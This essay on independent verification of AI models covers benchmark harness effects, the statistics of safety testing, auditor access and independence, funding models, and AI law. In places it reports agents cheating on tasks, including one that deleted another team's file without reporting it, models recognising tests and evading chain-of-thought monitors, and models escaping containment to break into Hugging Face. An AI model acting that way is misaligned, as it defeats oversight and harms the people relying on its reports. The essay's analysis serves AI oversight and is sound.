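That page lists ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses in a single column. The scores rise 92 points, from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the gain on the standard harness was about 55 points. The July figure came from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. A 55-point gain is still enormous, but more than a third of the apparent progress came from the change of setup. Neither of GPT-6 Astra's scores was hidden, since ARC Prize published both on launch day, according to The Next Web's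 *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before GPT-6 came out. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers tune the harness to each model's features, while ARC-AGI-3 deliberately uses a generic one. ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from official scores to keep comparisons fair.

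Both positions seem right to us, for different purposes. Someone comparing companies' models needs the standard harness, but someone asking whether a model could help build a weapon needs to know the best score a determined user could get, which a generic harness might badly understate. For the chatbot, the product's own harness matters most. A verifier should therefore ask for the developer's harness. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide to its harness for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a verifier that uses only the developer's harness relies on code it didn't write, so it should also run its own and publish both results.

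### Two per cent against five per cent

Suppose the verifier runs its own 400 trials on the invented chatbot and finds 20 unsafe replies, or 5%. The developer found 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The verifier first has to check whether chance could explain the gap of 3 percentage points.

If every trial is an independent draw, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.0118,

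or about 1.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0.7 to 5.3 points. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. If both tests had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would turn up only about once in 400 tries. The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, mostly because the verifier's test was small.

The trials may not be independent, though. The verifier might have written 40 scripts and run each one 10 times, and the chatbot might answer the same script in much the same way each time. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per script and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same script. With 10 runs and a correlation of 0.3, the verifier's variance is 3.7 times as large. For the same 20 unsafe replies, the interval for the gap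 widens to between −1.2 and 7.2 points, which includes zero, so chance could explain the gap. The verifier and the developer both need to publish which script each failure came from.

Even when the gap is clearly real, the interval doesn't explain it. The two parties might have tested different versions of the model, one might have tested without the safeguards, or the verifier might have used longer conversations. They might also disagree about what "unsafe" means, which they can check without running the model again if they have exchanged transcripts.

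A developer might count a reply as unsafe only if it encourages self-harm, while the verifier also counts replies that ignore a clear sign of crisis. In that case, they score both sets of transcripts under both rules.

| | Developer's rule | Verifier's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's 1,000 conversations | 20 unsafe (2%) | 46 unsafe (4.6%) |
| Verifier's 400 conversations | 9 unsafe (2.25%) | 20 unsafe (5%) |

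The two sets of conversations now give almost the same rate under either definition, so nearly all of the gap came from the difference in definitions. If the rates had still differed under a common definition, the verifier would have had to change the version, the safeguards, the prompt and the conversation length one at a time to find the cause. The transcripts can't show which definition is better, because that is a judgement about people in crisis.

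If a test has n independent trials and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 400 trials and no failures, the rate could be 0.75%, and with 1,000 it could be 0.3%. A chatbot that passed all 1,000 trials could still give 300 unsafe replies a year if it handled 100,000 crisis conversations. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

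Detecting small differences takes many trials. The developer and the verifier would each need about 3,800 to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate from a 3% rate.

Real tests have the same problem. Gray Swan's tracker includes a measure of how often agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, fall just outside that range, and their figures are uncertain too. We wouldn't put much weight on the order of models with similar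 rates, but the test clearly separates these three from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs.

### From the public interface to internal records

How much of the package a verifier can get depends on its access. At the shallowest level, it uses the same public interface as everyone else. This is enough to find many problems in a released product, and the developer can't influence the results. But the verifier can't switch the safeguards off, can't see the model's full reasoning and may not know when the company has changed the model.

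The next step is special access to the model itself, usually before release. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received two versions of the model, its raw chain of thought and a setup guide. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about key claims. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post that reported the results. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

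Companies also have models that they use only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. This was a pilot, but it shows that four competing developers will give one outside body this kind of access.

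Documents and staff can explain things that no test of the model would show. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers try to mark each place where non-public evidence shaped their conclusions. This seems like a good habit because readers can then see which conclusions they could check and which they have to take on trust.

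METR later spent months on what one of its staff called a "deep-access investigation" of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. When a verifier learns more in confidence, outsiders can follow less of its reasoning and have to rely more on its honesty.

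Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to make developers more comfortable giving auditors deep access. A few members of an audit team could visit the company's premises to read the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. We are less sure about the AI summaries, since the auditors would also have to check the system that wrote them.

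They also propose a scale for how much confidence an audit can support, from AI Assurance Level 1 to AI Assurance Level 4:

- At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Level 1 is the peak of practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
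- Level 2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

The scale is useful mainly because it keeps a shallow check from being mistaken for a deep one. For the chatbot, a Level 1 auditor might confirm that the published 200-trial test found three unsafe replies, or 1.5%, and explain what the test covered. An auditor who went through the company's test logs could find the four worse runs. Both audits could be competent and honest, but a reader who saw only the word "audited" would not know which one the company had bought.

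Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust the model and the software around it and people use it differently. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing areas such as company governance with reviews triggered by new releases or serious incidents, and constant automated checks on whatever changes fastest. A verifier's 5% figure for the chatbot would then apply only to the version and system prompt tested, and an update to either would void it until someone reran the test.

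### What a full handover can't fix

Some problems remain even if the developer hands over everything and the verifier is careful. For example, models can behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, which makes transcripts less reliable as evidence.

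This could produce the whole gap in the chatbot example. Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe replies to 5% of real users in crisis, but recognises 60% of the developer's scripted messages as tests and always replies safely to those. The developer will measure 2%. A verifier that reruns the same scripts will also measure 2%, and the agreement will look reassuring. Only a test that the chatbot can't distinguish from ordinary use would find the 5% rate, and real conversations are the obvious material for such a test.

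Test questions also leak. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has reviewed agent transcripts for what it calls "solution contamination", where an agent solves a task using information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. NIST found examples in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. People reviewed each reported case, but NIST says its search may have missed others.

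Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the tests and have to trust the company's results, although verifiers are supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary. Gray Swan publishes its results by model and environment, and it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to developers. One solution might be for a second verifier to rerun a sample of the private questions under a confidentiality agreement. Even then, anyone who sends the questions to a model through its developer's own interface risks showing them to the developer.

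Good tests also become outdated quickly. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 70.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra about four months later. With the adapter, the newest models now score so close to 100% that the test barely distinguishes them, and ARC Prize aims to launch a successor in early 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A safety framework that ties its safeguards to a particular benchmark score may need rewriting within a year.

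The last difficulty is that scores predict real use poorly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. The tasks come from one employer, so we wouldn't generalise too far, but the result fits ARC Prize's caution that its games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

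In Epoch's case, the benchmarks made the models look better at work than they were. Scripted tests would probably make the chatbot look safer than it is, because short scripts miss the failures that come after weeks of use. The developer could also give the verifier a sample of real conversations, with users' consent and names removed, to score under the same rules as the scripted ones. If the failure rate were 2% in the scripts and 6% in the real conversations, the verifier would know how far to trust the next scripted test.

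## Who should choose and pay the verifiers?

A verifier with full access can still write a lenient report if it wants the developer to hire it again. The best evidence on how much this matters, and on what stops it, comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year field experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

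Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant chose and paid. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

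The researchers took all 473 plants that needed such an audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the tests and left a small margin.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
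4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants' readings vary). Most of that fall came from the dirtiest plants, which could face the regulator's harshest penalties for being far over the limit.

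Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Each of these firms was compared with itself, and they reported more truthfully when the plant didn't choose and pay them. The result was much the same as in the overall comparison, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could add a bribe to the flat fee. Backchecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. And if randomly assigned auditors were paid less than the tests cost, they would have a reason to skip them. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain much. The new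 fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old price, but a firm that had been skipping the tests had to spend about 26,000 more to do them.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The failure of the old system seems most likely to carry over. Gujarat already certified auditors, limited how long they could keep a client, and could revoke their certificates. These safeguards did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors, and many proposals for AI verifiers rely on the same ones.

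The new system would be harder to copy, mainly because of backchecks. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instruments ten days later. But as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, an AI model can answer an identical prompt differently the second time, by luck or because someone has updated it or changed its settings. Suppose a verifier finds that 3% of the invented chatbot's replies are unsafe but reports 2% to please the company. A second verifier repeats the 400-trial test and gets 3%. The standard error of that gap is about 1.1 points, so an honest verifier's result could easily differ by a point through bad luck. If the same thing happened on ten tests, the average gap would be nearly three times its standard error and would be hard to attribute to chance. Gujarat's pay formula averaged nine pollutants, and an audit team could visit 15 plants a year.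 A verifier of frontier models may have only three clients, which could leave fewer results to average.

Backchecks could deter a good deal where they are possible. In the earlier collusion example, a 20% chance that a backcheck would expose the fault would raise the verifier's expected loss from $4m to $11.2m, the same increase that the affected group produced.

Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified for the same job. A laboratory that specialises in biological weapons can't check whether a model deceives its developers, so an official assigning AI verifiers at random might have only two or three candidates.

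Truthful reports reduced pollution only because the regulator acted on them. Between 2008 and 2011, Gujarat's regulator took 4,269 actions against the plants in the study, from warning letters to orders to cut off their electricity. Without a regulator that acts on it, an honest report on an AI model might only embarrass the developer.

### Rating agencies and Arthur Andersen

Finance has two large examples of auditors chosen by their clients, and both went badly. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid government-certified credit rating agencies to grade the risk. According to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a bank that didn't get the top grade would take the bundle to a more compliant agency.

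Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that incentives were to blame, as well as bad forecasting. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one credit rating agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge up front, which made the fee harder to tie to the grade, but issuers could still choose their agency.

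Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a new nonprofit overseer that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this.

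American companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. The penalties for failure are also weaker than they seem. Andersen's customers left it, but Scholl argues that governments have since chosen not to let another large accounting firm collapse because they feared having too few left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

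### The verifiers of 2026

AI verification is still a tiny industry. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most of the well-known ones are nonprofits, but accounting and consulting firms have begun to enter the field.

Funding for some verifiers has grown quickly. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months, compared with $13.6m in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40m. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said each of its main lines of work could use about $5m in 2026. At that rate, $71m would fund 14 lines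 of work for a year.

Staff and time look scarcer than money. METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October 2026, while the companies it checks have thousands. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but got four. According to the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

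Some tests cost too much for a small organisation. One evaluator told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a realistic test of hacking ability would require buying details of unpublished software flaws. Details of a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. In August 2026, two METR employees and a contractor investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the work. But METR has also disclosed that early access to unreleased models and free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to keep good relations with them.

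METR depends on the companies for access, which donors can't provide. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators who want companies to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what they avoid saying as a result.

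The Hugging Face investigation suggests one problem with letting developers choose their verifiers. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and cut. They deserve credit for saying so, and the worry is reasonable, but an auditor with a legal right of entry would not need to consider whether the next company would let it in.

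### Who decides what a verifier can publish

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with something like an employee's access. The negotiations that followed were largely about what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over this, partly because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

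Ten days later, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work inside the company. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only organisation on the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators on the middle tier can publish without permission, while those on the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps a right of approval over new evaluators while they learn how its models work. There is some sense in that, but the least established verifiers, which most need Anthropic's goodwill, are then the least free to criticise it.

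OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

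Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects to this and to the evaluators' lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the staff list matches Apollo's published terms.

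Employees' willingness to talk may matter as much as the contract. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

### Jobs, shares and side business

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they check, and some will again. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people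 at AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay points out that accountants who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw, and argues that many at METR would fail that test. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Both points seem right. A rule as strict as accountancy's might disqualify much of such a small field, so the practical remedy for now is to keep people off jobs where they have a conflict and to publish the reason.

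Evaluators who own shares in a developer can lose money by publishing damaging findings about it. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so a former employee who becomes an evaluator may still hold them. If an evaluator held $2m of a developer's shares, publishing a report that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost them $200,000. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

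Accenture's position is the closest match to Andersen's. Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test Anthropic's safeguards from inside the company. Accenture also has a deal with Anthropic to promote businesses' use of Anthropic's AI tools, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either company's press release. Anthropic has said that the work is too urgent to wait for a better funding system and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR has a milder version of the same problem because it has advised companies on their safety policies, and even an unpaid adviser might be slow to find fault with a policy it helped write.

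More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. More than 200 have now signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. They want evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports and the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except to the data of customers and other third parties. They also want no AI company to own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings, and they ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture would appear to fall short of the condition on other business, and Apollo of the one on access.

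The letter gives AEF-1 as a written example of such terms. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and includes questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest. Following the standard led SecureBio to disclose that it had got four days instead of 20, so the standard has already been useful.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. The paper also argues that the standard is weak on family and friends, and lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A few more questions on the form could close most of these gaps. The hope of future access is the hardest to address, because disclosure cannot remove it. As long as the developer decides which evaluators return, every evaluator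 has this conflict, even one with no shares, fee or friends in the industry.

### Who selects, who pays and who can dismiss

The main options differ in who holds each of these powers.

| Arrangement | Who selects the verifier | Who pays | Who can get rid of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires | Developer | Developer | Developer | The verifier may soften its report to keep the client |
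| Philanthropy | Developer, by granting access | Donors | Developer, by ending access; donors, by ending grants | Donors may have stakes of their own, and access still depends on goodwill |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through a levy | The fund | Developers may run the fund, or stop paying |
| State assignment | State officials | Probably the developer | The state, by withdrawing a licence | Officials must know who is competent |
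| Public budget | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Ministers may want growth, or cut the budget |

The first row describes the usual arrangement, in law as well as in practice. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under both the federal FRONTIER Act bill and Connecticut's new pilot scheme. It proposes compulsory insurance instead, which would give an insurer a financial stake in the assessment.

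When philanthropy funds a verifier, the developer no longer pays for the work but still controls access. METR is the best case for this model, and its arrangement with Anthropic is better than most contracts. But Gyges is right to complain that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at its own discretion. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

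Koivula and Tlaie give the most detailed proposal for the pooled fund. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at roughly $10m to $50m a year for the largest developers, about what big US companies pay for a financial audit. Five companies paying $30m each would raise $150m a year, around twice what METR raised in its best six months. The fund would select and pay the assessors and limit how long each could work with the same company. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

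The plan would start with the Frontier Model Forum, which the AI companies founded, and contributions would at first be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessments could leave. A compulsory levy would fix this, but who sits on the fund's board would still matter a great deal. Board membership would also matter for the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes it as similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run body that polices US brokerage firms. An argument for joint control is that each developer would want its rivals to face strict checks, though the developers might still agree to lenient checks for everyone.

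Having the state assign auditors comes closest to the Gujarat system. In November 2026, a panel of four experts appointed by California's governor recommended that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire them. It also wanted the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. The panel proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, so it seems to have expected the companies to keep paying. Its recommendation to consider assignment is notable because one of the four, Gillian Hadfield, has proposed a regulatory market in which each company chooses its own private regulator.

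The panel considered only catastrophic risk, so its recommendations wouldn't cover the invented chatbot. Its members argue that a system of licensed auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms. That may be true, but donors and famous laboratories are least likely to seek out clients like a small company with an unsafe companion product. Until the system grows, such a company would probably hire its own verifier or have none.

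Assigning verifiers could conflict with developers' worries about secrecy. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. If every company insisted on this, a state with a few dozen verifiers would soon have none left to assign. The restriction would also prevent verifiers from comparing several developers' models by the same method, which is one of the main benefits of using outside verifiers.

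Several governments already fund evaluators. The UK, Singapore, Canada and France all have national institutes that work on testing AI, according to AISI. Such an institute doesn't have to please clients or raise donations. But it depends on one government for money, and that government may also be courting the companies the institute tests. Without a legal right of access, the institute also has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with those companies.

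These arrangements can be combined. In Gujarat, a neutral party assigned the auditors and their pay came from a central pool. Plants there also faced closure if they refused an audit, which none of the AI proposals can take for granted. For AI, a right of entry that the developer can't withdraw may matter more than who pays. OpenAI didn't pay for the Hugging Face report, but the report's authors still thought about whether companies would invite them back.

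### Should verifiers compete?

Supporters of regulatory markets expect private verifiers that compete for clients to develop better and cheaper tests, as long as the government bars any that let standards slip. Freedman accepts that government oversight is essential. He told CNBC that without it, verifiers that rely on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

Scholl replies that developers are the customers and mostly want a quick, cheap certificate. The rating agencies also had government certification. Their penalties came years late and never threatened their survival, while refusing a generous rating would have lost them business immediately. Scholl also doubts that buyers of AI products would punish a lenient verifier, because they don't bear all the risks themselves and some might prefer a product with fewer restrictions.

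More serious faults could escape if developers choose their own verifiers. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and four of them catch a serious fault 90% of the time while the fifth catches it 50% of the time. If developers can tell which one is lenient and all hire it, half of the serious faults escape. If an official assigns verifiers at random, 18% escape. When developers choose, adding verifiers makes the problem worse because it raises the chance that at least one is lenient. If each verifier has a 20% chance of being lenient, that chance rises from 67% with five verifiers to 89% with ten.

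The example assumes that the government doesn't notice the lenient verifier. If the government noticed, it could withdraw that verifier's licence, and competition among the other four would do no harm. So the disagreement is about how quickly a government can detect leniency. Detection might take months for frequent harms that can be clearly measured. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a lenient verifier and a strict one could have identical records for years.

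Scholl concedes that random assignment would remove the temptation to please clients, but argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. Gujarat's experience suggests that this is too pessimistic. Auditors there couldn't compete for clients, but in the second year they competed on accuracy, and the more accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the bottom quarter. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, though not from the randomised comparison, that this incentive alone improved reporting. A state could go further and assign more work to the most accurate verifiers.

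Gujarat rewarded auditors for agreeing with a second reading of the same pollutant by the same method. If an AI verifier invented a better test for the chatbot and found unsafe replies that the backcheckers' older test missed, it would look inaccurate under that formula and earn less. The scheme would need a second payment for new faults that another party can reproduce, perhaps from the transcripts, and a check that the verifier wasn't exaggerating trivial faults to collect that payment.

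## What should governments require, and who checks the governments?

Access that a developer can't withdraw has to be required by law. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to outside evaluators, but they could still end it. Only a state can compel a developer to open its records, fine it for refusing, bar unregistered people from selling audits, or take a model off the market against the developer's will.

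Governments also hold secrets that some tests depend on. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, wants the government to review powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he argued in November 2026 that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace that review.

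Suppose a verifier reports that a companion chatbot gives unsafe replies to 5% of users in crisis. The company can ignore the report. A regulator that could fine the company every day until it fixed the fault would be much harder to ignore. But the same powers make a bad government more dangerous than a bad verifier, because besides misleading people, it can halt a harmless model or shield a favoured company from complaints.

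### What California, Congress and the European Union require

California has AI laws in force and more on the way. Congress has only a bill, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which neither chamber has passed. The European Union's AI Act is law, though some of its duties don't apply yet.

| | California | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Above 10²⁵, presumed to pose "systemic risk" |
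| Outside checks | Voluntary audits | Yearly audit for large developers; a licensed IVO for the largest | External evaluators under a voluntary code, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1m per violation | $1m per violation per day; $10m per day for defying an emergency order | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
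| Power to halt a model | None yet | Yes, by the Secretary of Commerce | Yes, by the European Commission |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue those that don't. The law doesn't require anyone to hire an outside auditor.

Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 create a profession of AI auditors but don't require companies to use them. AB 1405 sets up a state register, and from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and can't evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject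 of the audit. For example, someone who left a developer's safety testing team in May couldn't audit that team's tests until the following May.

The other law, SB 813, lets registered auditors apply to become IVOs by showing they have the expertise to assess AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. Each IVO must report yearly to the state agency in charge and to the legislature, and must include the funding sources that bear on its independence.

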